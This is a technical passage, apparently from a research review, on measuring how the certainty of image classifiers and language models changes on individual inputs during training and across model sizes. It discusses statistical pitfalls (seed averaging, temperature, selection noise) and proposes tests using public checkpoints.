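Averaging the runs' probabilities before computing entropy can produce a false trend. If all the runs start out certain of "honeycomb" and half of them end up certain of "corn", the entropy of the averaged probabilities rises from 0 to 1 bit. The average of the runs' own entropies is 0 bits at both the start and the end, because every run finishes as certain as it started.

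Training runs can disagree more with each other while all of them improve. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of Pythia models, a family of openly released language models, across five seeds. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000 of training, the seeds' predictions moved sharply apart while log loss kept falling. They later converged for the larger models, but hardly at all for the smallest. Someone who plotted only the probabilities averaged across seeds could easily mistake this divergence for falling certainty.

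The entropy of averaged probabilities also depends on the number of runs. If each run is certain of one of two labels at random, a single run gives 0 bits, two runs give 0.5 bits on average, and a very large number gives 1 bit. Comparing an average of 5 small models with an average of 10 large ones would therefore overstate the large models' entropy relative to the small models'. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes the split into average entropy and disagreement as the field's default "despite known failures under finite ensembles".

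The average of the separate runs' entropies is the relevant figure for someone who will use a single network, while the entropy of the averaged probabilities matters to someone who will use the runs as an ensemble.

### A change in temperature can look like a change on one input

Suppose an old model gives two labels the scores (3, 0), and a new model gives every input exactly half the old scores, here (1.5, 0). Halving the scores is the same as doubling the temperature, so entropy rises on every input, in this case from 0.28 to 0.69 bits, even though the new model has learned nothing different about any of them. Fitting a temperature to each model removes the difference.

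A correlation between the two models would not reveal the problem. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two simple language models that differ only in temperature would be almost perfectly correlated.

Each run therefore needs its own temperature, fitted on labelled inputs that are not part of the test. For an ensemble, *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the alternatives of a shared temperature or a single correction after averaging. A temperature shared between small and large models would leave in place the difference that the researcher wants to remove.

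The order of temperature scaling and averaging also matters, because averaging lowers confidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) found that well-calibrated networks do not produce a well-calibrated average. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found this underconfidence in ensemble forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, and corrected it by temperature scaling after averaging. So an ensemble needs a correction after averaging, whereas a study of single runs should scale each run, compute its entropy and then average the entropies.

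After recalibration, a rise in entropy on an input means the model has become less certain about that input relative to its general level of certainty. The uncalibrated figures are still worth keeping, since a system that acts on uncalibrated confidence will respond to the change in those figures. An error in a run's fitted temperature shifts its entropy in the same direction on nearly all inputs, so changes on different inputs are not independent evidence.

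### Extreme inputs look less extreme the second time

Suppose entropy has not changed on any of 10,000 inputs, but each measured change has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits. The 100 inputs with the largest measured rises will show an average rise of about 0.27 bits. If the same 100 inputs are measured again with new seeds, their average change will be about zero. If some of the inputs really did change, the selected ones will usually keep only part of their rise.

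Hard inputs make this worse because they are noisier. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, ranked CIFAR-10 training pictures by various measures of difficulty and found that the scores of hard pictures generally varied more between runs. Even when they averaged each score over five runs, a picture's rank typically changed by 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000 (3% to 10%) in a second set of five runs.

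Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, found a similar problem with maths questions that earlier researchers had called "unlearnable" for language models. Such labels depend on how often a model solves a question in a limited number of attempts. The team used one unchanged model to select the hard questions twice, with 32 new attempts at each question. Of the questions in either set, 80% were in both, compared with 75% for separately trained models. New attempts alone therefore reproduced about four fifths of the apparent disagreement between training runs.

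The selection rule mattered even more. From the same candidates, one way of combining five training runs left 74 "unlearnable" questions and another left 228. A classifier's probabilities have no such sampling noise, but choosing a rule after looking at the results carries the same danger.

The remedy is to select inputs with one set of seeds and measure the change with another. Kaplun and colleagues did something similar for accuracy: they chose the CIFAR-10-Neg pictures with one architecture and tested them with a second. They did not do this for the corn photograph, so we don't know how typical its profile is.

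### A score that only counts wrong turns grows with noise

Random wiggles in a profile increase its non-monotonicity score, because movements in the right direction never cancel those in the wrong one.

Measurement noise raises the expected score even for an input whose true entropy stays constant. If each checkpoint's measured value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, each step between checkpoints adds σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, to the expected score for such an input. With σ at 0.05 bits and 30 checkpoints, that comes to about 0.8 bits. Doubling the number of checkpoints roughly doubles it, and quadrupling the number of seeds halves it.

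Noise usually affects real profiles less than this. Neighbouring checkpoints of the same run share much of their error, and on a steep slope a small wiggle doesn't reverse the direction. Smoothing also helps, and Kaplun and colleagues smoothed their CIFAR-10 curves. But they compared the scores with a fixed cut-off of 0.1 rather than with the score that noise alone would produce. The ImageNet experiments used 10 seeds, so before any smoothing, two switches from right to wrong, each in a single run, would put a picture past the cut-off. This is a good reason to treat "at least a quarter of pictures" as an upper-end figure until someone repeats the count with a noise baseline.

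The same issue affects their comparison with pretrained networks. They tested each network trained from scratch about 60 times and each pretrained one about 30 times, so noise had more chances to produce wiggles in the from-scratch curves. This may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Directly comparing two accuracy levels chosen in advance avoids the accumulation. Someone who needs the score can estimate its noise level by fitting the closest curve that never moves the wrong way, then repeatedly adding errors of realistic size to that curve and recomputing the score.

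### A test on public checkpoints

Researchers can test for rising entropy without training any models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Researchers could use these to test whether the 410-million-parameter model is less certain than the 70-million-parameter model on some multiple-choice questions.

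ARC Easy and SciQ, two sets of science questions, would suit this because all five sizes do better than guessing on them. The probabilities that a model gives to the answer options, divided by their sum, serve as its output probabilities. With four options the maximum entropy is 2 bits. The test could go as follows:

1. **Choose independent runs.** Two of the 410-million runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in loss and ended up as outliers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) singled out the same two by comparing their predictions with those of the other seeds. Runs of different sizes may also share a data order if they have the same seed number. Using seeds 1 to 4 for the small model and 5 to 8 for the large one avoids both problems.
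2. **Fix the rules.** Before looking at any results, write down the entropy cut-off (say 1 bit) and the threshold (say, that the share of runs above the cut-off rises by at least 0.75).
3. **Recalibrate.** Fit one temperature per run on half of the questions. Compute the entropy of each run on the other half, and keep the unscaled values too.
4. **Count against the mixed groups.** Find the share of questions that reach the threshold from small to large. Then form two groups of two small and two large runs each, and find the share that reaches it between the groups, averaged over all such splits. The first share minus the second estimates a lower bound on the share of questions where the large model is more often uncertain.
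5. **Confirm individual questions.** Take the questions with the largest rises and measure them again with runs that played no part in the selection, such as seeds 5 to 8 of the small model and the original run and seeds 1, 2 and 9 of the large one. Report the second figure.
6. **Check the labels.** Mix the confirmed questions with ordinary ones and have someone judge the official answers without knowing which are which.

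The method can work with only four runs per size. When Zhong and colleagues used four pretrained networks per size instead of ten, their bound for the smallest BERT against the largest was still 2.7%.

In a comparison of early and late checkpoints of one model size, the early ones should come from different seeds than the late ones, because checkpoints from the same run are not independent. Overall accuracy must also have risen from the early checkpoints to the late ones, but van der Wal and colleagues found that it fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 for every size except the largest.

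Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can reduce the noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), averaging each question's result over five consecutive checkpoints increased the difference between two models from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. For entropy, one would average the entropies rather than the probabilities, though this might hide a very brief rise.

Researchers can now train image classifiers with many different random seeds so quickly that noise need not be a serious obstacle. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a training recipe fast enough for 1,000 runs in about an hour. If the entropy of the predictions for a picture varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, ten runs determine its average to within about 0.16 bits, and 1,000 runs to within about 0.016. Researchers should switch off the recipe's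 option to combine predictions for several altered copies of each picture, because combining predictions changes their entropy. Repeating the runs with wider networks or more epochs would then show which pictures the classifier really becomes less certain about.

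## Do language models show the same pattern?

Zhong and colleagues found that larger BERT models got some inputs wrong that smaller ones got right, but they had fine-tuned those models to choose from a short list of labels. A language model that writes text is also a classifier, but it chooses from a much longer list. It gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) used one model with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, so the entropy of its next-token prediction can be at most 16.6 bits.

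Every position in a text is a separate input with its own trend, and a single novel contains over a hundred thousand such inputs. The label is the token the author wrote next. Several other tokens would often have fit equally well, so ambiguity is much more common in text than in photographs.

### Loss on one token and entropy over all of them

Most studies of single tokens record the log loss on the token that came next, or its perplexity, which is one divided by the probability the model gave to that token. Neither is the entropy of the whole prediction. Take the words "She poured herself a glass of" and two invented models:

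| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "water" | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Probability of "milk" | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Probability of "wine" | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.57 bits | 1.57 bits |
| Log loss if the text says "milk" | 4.32 bits | 1.74 bits |
| Log loss if the text says "water" | 0.15 bits | 1.32 bits |

As with the corn photograph, the rise in entropy doesn't depend on the true label, but the change in loss does. Going from the second model back to the first, entropy falls while the loss on "milk" rises, so a rising loss on one token does not show that a model has become less certain.

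The probability p of the actual token does put some limits on the entropy H. With V tokens in the vocabulary,

h(p) ≤ H ≤ h(p) + (1 − p) log₂(V − 1), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For a given probability p on the correct token, entropy is lowest when one other token has all the remaining probability, and highest when the remainder is spread evenly over all the other tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, entropy is at most 0.24 bits if p is 0.99, and at least 1 bit if p is 0.5. If p drops from 0.99 to 0.5, entropy must therefore rise. But when p is 1/32, a loss of 5 bits, entropy can be anywhere from 0.2 to 15.3 bits, so knowing the loss barely narrows down the entropy.

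Scheibner and colleagues measured loss and entropy for four models on the same collection of web pages. When the models had a long stretch of preceding text, average loss and average entropy agreed closely in three of them. In the fourth, Qwen3 8B, entropy was consistently lower than loss. Even where the averages agreed, the distributions differed, because losses had a long tail of surprising tokens that entropies lacked.

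### Tokens that become less likely during training

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, followed single tokens through the training of OPT, a family of language models from Meta. They used six model sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, with 18 to 36 checkpoints for each. The main test text was 50 book excerpts, which gave 102,350 inputs.

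For each input, they divided the perplexity at every checkpoint i by the perplexity at a starting checkpoint j, for example 10% of the way through training. They then fitted a straight line:

PPLᵢ / PPLⱼ = α + β(i − j)

The slope β decided the category:

- **Rising:** β is above zero, with a p-value below 0.05.
- **Falling:** β is below zero, with a p-value below 0.05.
- **Flat:** the slope is not significant, and the first and last values are within 5% of the series average.

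About 60% of the tokens fitted one of these categories, and the rest moved too erratically to classify. Flat tokens were mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation, which the models had already learned. Rising tokens appeared at every model size, even though perplexity over the whole validation set was falling. Xia and colleagues compared the rising tokens' parts of speech and positions in the text with those of ordinary tokens, but saw no clear difference and could not work out what the rising tokens had in common.

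The rule for "rising" sets no minimum size for the change, so a token whose probability falls steadily from 0.99 to 0.98 qualifies. Some tokens also qualify by chance. If the errors at different checkpoints were independent, about 2.5% of tokens with no trend would count as rising, and neighbouring checkpoints share much of their error, which raises that figure. The share of rising tokens is therefore a poor estimate of how many tokens the models really got worse at.

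A comparison between model sizes is more convincing. The team took the tokens whose perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model and checked them in the larger models, where chance events in the 1.3-billion run should have no effect. Perplexity rose there too, then fell. Tokens that got worse in the 6.7-billion model also got worse in the larger ones, but only the 175-billion model later improved on them. Tokens that got worse in the 175-billion model were still improving in the small models, and began to get worse in the 13- and 30-billion models only near the end of training. The models seem to go through much the same sequence, with the larger ones getting further along it. But they all trained on the same text, so an oddity in it could have affected every size.

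Xia and colleagues also plotted perplexity on these groups of tokens against perplexity on the whole validation set. These plots are close to learning profiles, with validation perplexity in place of global accuracy. The curves for different model sizes mostly overlapped. This gives some support for treating training time and model size as interchangeable, as Kaplun and colleagues had assumed for images.

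The main exception was the group of tokens chosen because their perplexity rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. That model's perplexity on them kept rising, while in larger models with the same validation perplexity it had already started to fall. Part of this gap comes from selecting the tokens based on that one model.

These results concern the probability of the token that came next. Some of the rises were probably rises in entropy, and the limits above would prove this for any token that started nearly certain and ended with a probability near 0.5. The paper gives trends only for groups of tokens, which isn't enough to count such cases.

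### Fluent texts that larger models find less likely

The same team found it surprisingly hard to find whole texts to which larger models assign a lower probability than smaller ones do. When they replaced between 20% and 100% of the tokens in real text with random ones, perplexity still fell as models grew, even at 100%. Larger models also had lower perplexity on both the right and wrong options in 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

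They succeeded by generating text from the difference between two models' probabilities. At each step, they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's, set any negative results to zero and rescaled the rest. If the small model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the large one gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, only the first token can be chosen. Each text began with five tokens from a real document and continued for another 50.

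The resulting texts are grammatical but make little sense. In one, the narrator wakes a sleeping husband and then discovers that the narrator is also asleep. Among fully trained models, larger ones had higher perplexity on these texts. The method nearly guarantees a difference between the 125-million-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models, but the sizes in between followed the same trend. Perplexity also rose with size in GPT-Neo, a separate model family trained on different data.

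Perplexity on these texts fell during training for the 125-million-parameter model, fell and then rose for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and mainly rose for still larger models. Xia and colleagues conclude that every model first learns to assign such texts higher probability, and that only the larger ones unlearn this. Both stages are clearest in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Like the answer "honeycomb" for the corn photograph, the fluent nonsense is an early answer that better models drop, but they can drop it without becoming less certain. For the opening "Fortunately, the day wasn't all", the subtraction produced "that great", whereas the 30-billion model on its own continued with "bad". The loss on "that great" will rise even if the model has simply become surer of "bad".

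### Single tokens across finished models

To see what changes when a larger model replaces a smaller one, we need to compare finished models. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss of models from the Pythia family on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers.

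Loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but more often it improved at several sizes. The paper interprets this through a theory in which models learn separate skills one at a time, roughly in order of usefulness, so the smooth curve of average loss is the sum of many small drops. In this theory, loss falls suddenly on a token that depends on one skill and in stages on a token that depends on several.

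The paper discusses only improvements, but its theory allows predictions for some tokens to get worse. Learning a skill lowers the average loss over the tokens that use it, but the loss on some of those tokens can still rise. In the invented example, a model that learns that people also drink milk and wine does better overall, but has a higher loss each time the author wrote "water".

Michaud and colleagues had one training run per model size and point out that an abrupt drop could therefore be noise. The same would be true of an abrupt rise. Van der Wal and colleagues released Pythia runs with ten seeds, which could settle whether such changes are noise for models of up to 410 million parameters.

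Their results also show why loss is an awkward substitute for entropy. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and their share grew with model size, but they contributed little to the average. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, where the loss barely constrains the entropy.

### Easy and hard exam questions

Multiple-choice questions are closer to image classification, because each has a short list of answers with one marked correct. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, an exam with four options per question. They found that accuracy stays flat as training compute increases, then climbs steeply from about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

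They scored each answer by −(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the right option divided by the total for all four. A perfect answer scores 0 and an even guess scores −0.56. They sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and plotted each group's score against compute:

- On the hardest questions, the score followed a U shape, getting worse at first and then better.
- On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose again for good.

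The two early trends roughly cancelled each other out, which would explain the flat stretch in overall accuracy. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, to different degrees, in five BIG-Bench tasks when they used three difficulty groups.

Their example of a hard question asks which way heat doesn't flow under the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is D, "cold to hot without external energy". Models below the threshold gave options A to D average probabilities of 0.24, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.18. Wu and Lo suggest that these models overlooked the word "doesn't", since C would be right without it.

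The entropy of the four averages is 1.98 bits out of a possible 2, so this case is not much like the corn photograph, where weak networks were certain and wrong. Individual models may have been more certain than the averages suggest and disagreed with one another, but the figures show no confident wrong answer that larger models became less certain about.

### Could the sorting create the curves?

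Wu and Lo defined a question's difficulty by the average score of the models below the threshold, and then plotted the same models. An "easy" question is therefore one on which the small models did well, whatever the reason.

Independent noise would have only a modest effect. Suppose 36 small models all guess, and the probability each gives to the right answer varies around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Averaging over the models reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, so the easiest tenth of the questions would average about 0.285. In Wu and Lo's example of an easy question, the small models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.44, far higher than independent noise would produce.

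A habit that many small models share could do much more. Suppose the tiniest models give every option 0.25. Somewhat larger ones know no more, but have a habit of preferring option A, which they give 0.40 while the others get 0.20 each. Models just below the threshold have lost the habit and are back at 0.25. If A is right for a quarter of the questions, the average probability of the right answer is:

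| | Tiniest models | Models with the habit | Models near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where A is right | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| All other questions | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| All questions | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sorting by average score puts the questions with answer A in the easy group, although no question is harder than any other. Scores in that group then rise and fall, scores on the rest fall and rise, and the overall average stays flat. Entropy goes from 2 bits to 1.92 and back to 2 on every question, so in this case you couldn't tell from the difficulty groups where certainty falls.

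Something like this may partly explain the MMLU result. In both of Wu and Lo's example questions, the small models gave option D the lowest probability. The right answer is D for the hard question and A for the easy one. Two questions are weak evidence, though, and the overlooked "doesn't" is a good explanation for the result on one of them.

Sorting cannot explain the steady improvement above the threshold, at least after the first recovery, because the models above it were not used to define difficulty. Wu and Lo also used the curves to make forecasts. They fitted the easiest and hardest thirds separately, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two fits. The average predicted the climb on MMLU, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. The early curves therefore seem to have some predictive value, though Wu and Lo chose the flexible fifth-degree polynomial for the easy group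 after seeing the shape of its curve.

A better test would use half of the model families to sort the questions, plot the other half, and shuffle the answer options. It would focus on the range where scores on easy questions fall. If probability there moves from the right answer to the other three, entropy rises, but if all of the shifted probability goes to one wrong answer, entropy may fall. Wu and Lo's score can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on p.

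### Disagreement shrinks slowly

Another approach is to test whether models of the same size agree with each other more as that size increases. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared groups of two or more similar models, including Pythia models with different seeds, and pooled each group's predictions by averaging the log probabilities. They measured disagreement as the reduction in loss from pooling, which is zero if all the models in the group agree.

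Disagreement fell in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters. For the public model families, γ was between 0.118 and 0.200, and for a family of small character-by-character models that the team trained, it was 0.082. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduced disagreement by only 17% to 37%. Halving it would take models 32 times larger at the fastest rate and about 4,700 times larger at the slowest. In some families the training data also grew with model size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of parameter count.

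Disagreement declined most slowly on high-entropy tokens, which are hard to predict. The team sorted the tokens of recent web pages into six groups by their entropy under one fixed model, OLMo-7B, and measured disagreement among Pythia models of different sizes on each group. This avoids the problem with the MMLU groups, because OLMo-7B is not one of the tested models and each group contains the same tokens at every model size.

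Larger models can disagree less with each other even though each one is less certain. For example, small models may each be certain of a different token, while larger models all split their probability evenly among those tokens.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested how well a single model's entropy predicts its error, meaning how far its predictions are from those of a much stronger model. For the character models, entropy was a better predictor than disagreement at every size. But at the largest size tested in each public family, entropy explained 10% to 27% of the variation in error across positions, while disagreement explained 27% to 54%. So in the larger public models, high entropy on a token is weak evidence that the model has failed to learn something. A rise in entropy from one size to the next would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

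Disagreement also depends on how much training the models share. Among the character models, copies that shared the first half of their training showed about 63% less disagreement than fully separate runs. Anyone who saves compute by branching replicates off a half-trained model will therefore underestimate the noise.

### Rises hidden in a falling average

Even the results for the six groups of tokens are averages. If disagreement or entropy falls by 0.2 bits on 900 tokens and rises by 0.5 bits on another 100, the average falls by 0.13 bits. A group's curve can therefore fall smoothly while the value rises on a tenth of its tokens, or on a larger share if the rises are smaller. Finding those tokens requires per-token values from several runs at each size.

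No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted the tokens on which entropy rises as models get larger. Some have made similar measurements. Scheibner and colleagues, for example, measured entropy on fixed text, but their four models came from different families, and they report averages and distributions rather than changes on individual tokens.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters within families, measuring entropy on text that each model had generated itself. They found that entropy per token rises as the generated text gets longer, and that on stories and encyclopedia articles it rises at similar rates in small and large models. But after the first generated token, each model is continuing a different text, so these results provide little evidence about how certain a small and a large model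 would be about the same sentence.

The data needed for a first count of positions where entropy rises with model size may already exist. To compare entropy with error, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues calculated the entropy of one model at each size in four public families, using 1,280 fixed positions. Comparing the values at each position would show where entropy rises. Rises that recur with other seeds would be good candidates for a real effect, although the positions come from only 40 texts and so are not fully independent. The comparison would have to stay within one family because different families often divide text into different tokens. Predicting "honeycomb" as one token is a different task from predicting "honey" first.

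## Why does certainty fall on some inputs as a model improves?

Work on image networks suggests four causes for a rise in entropy on an input: a misleading cue loses its influence, the network detects a second valid label, other training examples shift the prediction, or the network fits wrong training labels late in training. Each cause should affect the rest of the entropy curve differently, so a full learning profile is more useful here than a comparison of two models. Some training methods also lower confidence on every input, but that would not explain why entropy rises on only a few.

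### A misleading cue loses its influence

Kaplun and colleagues show a photograph of a coffee mug with a Dalmatian printed on it. The printed dog misleads weaker networks, while stronger ones rely more on the shape of the whole object. The corn photograph may be similar, with weaker networks misled by the pattern of kernels.

Suppose the spots give "Dalmatian" a raw score of 3 at every stage of training, while the score for "mug" climbs from 0 to 6 as the network learns about handles and rims. Entropy over these two labels should rise from 0.28 bits to 1 bit, when the scores are equal, and then fall back to 0.28 bits.

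The same rise and fall in entropy appears whenever a network moves gradually from one confident answer to another. At the switch, the two leading labels are tied at a probability of 0.5 or less, so entropy is at least 1 bit. The pattern is therefore consistent with a misleading cue, but we can't tell from it which cue was involved, or whether a cue caused it at all. The fall may be missing if even the best network in the series isn't good enough to complete the switch.

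The best-known candidate for such a cue is texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) describes pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People identified that picture as a cat, while convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image networks at the time, classified it as an elephant.

If better networks rely more on shape, that would help explain the mug example. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found some evidence that they do in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Among 16 strong ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones chose shape over texture more often. But when the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on blurred, noisy and recoloured pictures, with milder cropping and more epochs, its share of shape-based answers rose from 19.5% to 62.2% while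 its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

The texture finding itself is in dispute. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, found that networks preferred shape once the test resembled the ones psychologists use with children. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that in the combined pictures the texture covered the background as well as the object, and brought pieces of outline with it. They instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept:

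| | Texture smoothed away | Picture cut into 3 × 3 tiles and shuffled | Picture cut into 6 × 6 tiles and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |

The network could do without fine texture or the overall layout, but it needed medium-sized parts of objects, which the 6 × 6 grid cuts up. Burgert and colleagues call this a reliance on local shape. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture showed much less of this reliance and kept 62% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, compared with 76% for people. The printed Dalmatian fits this account at least as well as the texture account, because the drawing has its own outline.

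The claim that networks learn texture first and shape later is also doubtful. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network picks up most of its information about shape in the first few epochs, though it may not use that information in its answers. In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels made wrong, and estimated the shares of units in its last convolutional layer that encoded shape and texture. As test error fell during the first dozen epochs, the share for shape fell and the share for texture rose, which is the opposite of a shift from texture to shape. Another architecture, MobileNetV2, showed the reverse relation, so there may be no general rule.

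The edited pictures in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* are better evidence for the broader idea, because networks followed simple statistics on them mainly early in training.

None of these studies measured entropy on single pictures. Covering the printed dog on the mug and running the same checkpoints again would be a direct test. If the dog is the cue, the early checkpoints should stop favouring "Dalmatian", and the switch from dog to mug should disappear, along with the rise in entropy.

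### The network detects a second valid label

It makes sense for better networks to be less certain about the photograph of a Dalmatian with a soccer ball, because both objects are there. A weak network that misses the ball might give "Dalmatian" a probability of 0.95 and "soccer ball" 0.05, an entropy of 0.29 bits. Suppose that 70% of training pictures with a dog and a ball are labeled as the dog and 30% as the ball. Expected log loss is then lowest with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which have an entropy of 0.88 bits. Entropy should therefore rise as a network learns these frequencies and stay high as it improves further.

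This prediction depends on the training labels. If the people who labelled the pictures always chose the dog, a better network could learn that habit, and entropy would fall again.

Softmax also contributes because its probabilities must sum to 1, so a network can't give two labels 0.95 each, even when it detects both objects clearly. It can produce the same 0.5 and 0.5 split for a blurred animal that could be either of two species and for the picture that clearly shows both the Dalmatian and its ball. A network with a separate yes-or-no output for each label could give both labels a high probability, so the rise in entropy should disappear for pictures that clearly show both objects.

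Researchers can check whether a network's uncertainty about a picture is reasonable by comparing it with how much people disagree about the label. CIFAR-10H contains labels from many people for each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10. If 30 out of 50 people call a picture a cat and 20 call it a dog, the labels have an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a network that gives cat a probability of 0.6 and dog 0.4 is about as uncertain as it should be.

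In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) trained a network on these 10,000 pictures with a single label for each, and tracked the distance between its probabilities and the human ones. Before the network began to overfit, a running average of its predictions was slightly closer to the human labels than the predictions themselves, and the difference was larger on the hardest pictures. So networks pick up some of the human disagreement from single labels, but they lose it on pictures they train on for long enough, because they memorise the one label. The prediction "stays high" therefore applies only to test pictures.

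CIFAR-10H covers the same test pictures that Kaplun and colleagues scored for entropy, so its human labels could be compared with those scores picture by picture. If second labels cause most of the rises, the pictures with the highest scores should be those on which people disagree, and the networks' final probabilities should resemble the split in human labels.

Some pictures are too hard even for the best networks, so high entropy in those networks isn't enough to show that a picture has several valid labels. Kaplun and colleagues describe hard pictures on which entropy stays high and the right label is often missing from the top five predictions. Telling the two cases apart requires checking which labels share the probability. A split between "Dalmatian" and "soccer ball" would suggest two valid labels, while a thin spread over twenty unrelated objects would not.

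Ambiguity does not explain every case either. Kaplun and colleagues attribute only some falls in accuracy to ambiguous or wrong labels, and the pictures in CIFAR-10-Neg are clearly labelled.

### Other training examples pull on the prediction

Training on one picture changes the predictions for others, because the same weights produce all of them. Ren and colleagues derived a formula for this effect. Let x be the picture whose prediction we follow, and u the training picture behind one update. Then

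q′(x) − q(x) ≈ η · A(x) · K(x, u) · (y(u) − q(u))

Here q(x) and q′(x) are the probabilities for x before and after the update, and η is the learning rate. The remaining terms are easiest to read from right to left:

- y(u) − q(u) measures how wrong the network is on u. The vector y(u) has a 1 for the label of u and a 0 for every other label. A picture that the network already classifies correctly and with near certainty has a tiny gap and hardly any pull.
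- K(x, u) measures how similar the two pictures are to the network. It is large when the same small changes to the weights would move the raw scores of both. The literature calls it the empirical neural tangent kernel.
- A(x) determines how far the prediction for x can move, by converting changes in raw scores into changes in probability. With two labels at p and 1 − p, its entries have size p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

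Suppose the model gives x the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and gives u (0.8, 0.2), but u has the second label. The gap for u is (−0.8, 0.8). If the learning rate times the similarity is 0.1, an update on u lowers the first probability for x by 0.1 × 0.09 × 1.6, or about 0.014. Entropy on x rises from 0.47 to 0.51 bits, although the update used only u. If x had started at an even split, the same update would have moved its probabilities by 0.04.

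The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, so it is least accurate when that rate is high, which is often the case early in training.

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), uses handwritten digits to show how training on one input changes predictions for others. After one update on a 4, the network gave more probability to "4" when shown a 9, while its prediction for a 0 barely changed. These effects accumulated over many updates, then faded as training neared its end. This would fit a temporary rise in entropy on some of the 9s, though Ren reports probabilities, not entropy.

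The thesis also restates the formula for log-probabilities, where the term that slows changes to confident predictions largely disappears. An unlikely label's log-probability can rise steadily while its probability stays close to zero. A network may therefore seem confident in a wrong answer for a long time and then abandon it quickly, so widely spaced checkpoints could miss the uncertain stage.

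#### The zig-zag path of a hard example

Ren and colleagues used the formula to explain a curious pattern in training. They created artificial data points from three overlapping classes, for which they could calculate the true label probabilities, and trained small networks on them. A point could be hard because it happened to get an improbable label, for example a point deep inside class B with the label A. The predictions for such points first moved towards the true probabilities and then turned towards the training label. With invented numbers, the path looks like this:

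| Stage | A (training label) | B (most probable label) | C | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 bits |
| Near the true probabilities | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.75 bits |
| Turning towards the training label | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.23 bits |
| End | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 bits |

At the start, the network's predictions are nearly even, so the gap between prediction and label is large for every example. In each epoch, the hard point gets one update, while its neighbours get many, and most of these push its prediction towards B because most of the neighbours have that label. As the network learns the neighbours, their gaps shrink and their updates affect the hard point less. The hard point's gap has meanwhile grown, so its own update now outweighs theirs and moves the prediction towards its own label.

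The zig-zag was harder to find in real pictures. While a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, its predictions for a hard picture fluctuated so much that the pattern appeared only after smoothing with a running average. Smoothing over time can create uncertainty, just as averaging over training runs can, so the smoothed paths are good evidence of where predictions tend to go but weaker evidence that entropy rises.

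#### Test pictures have no pull of their own

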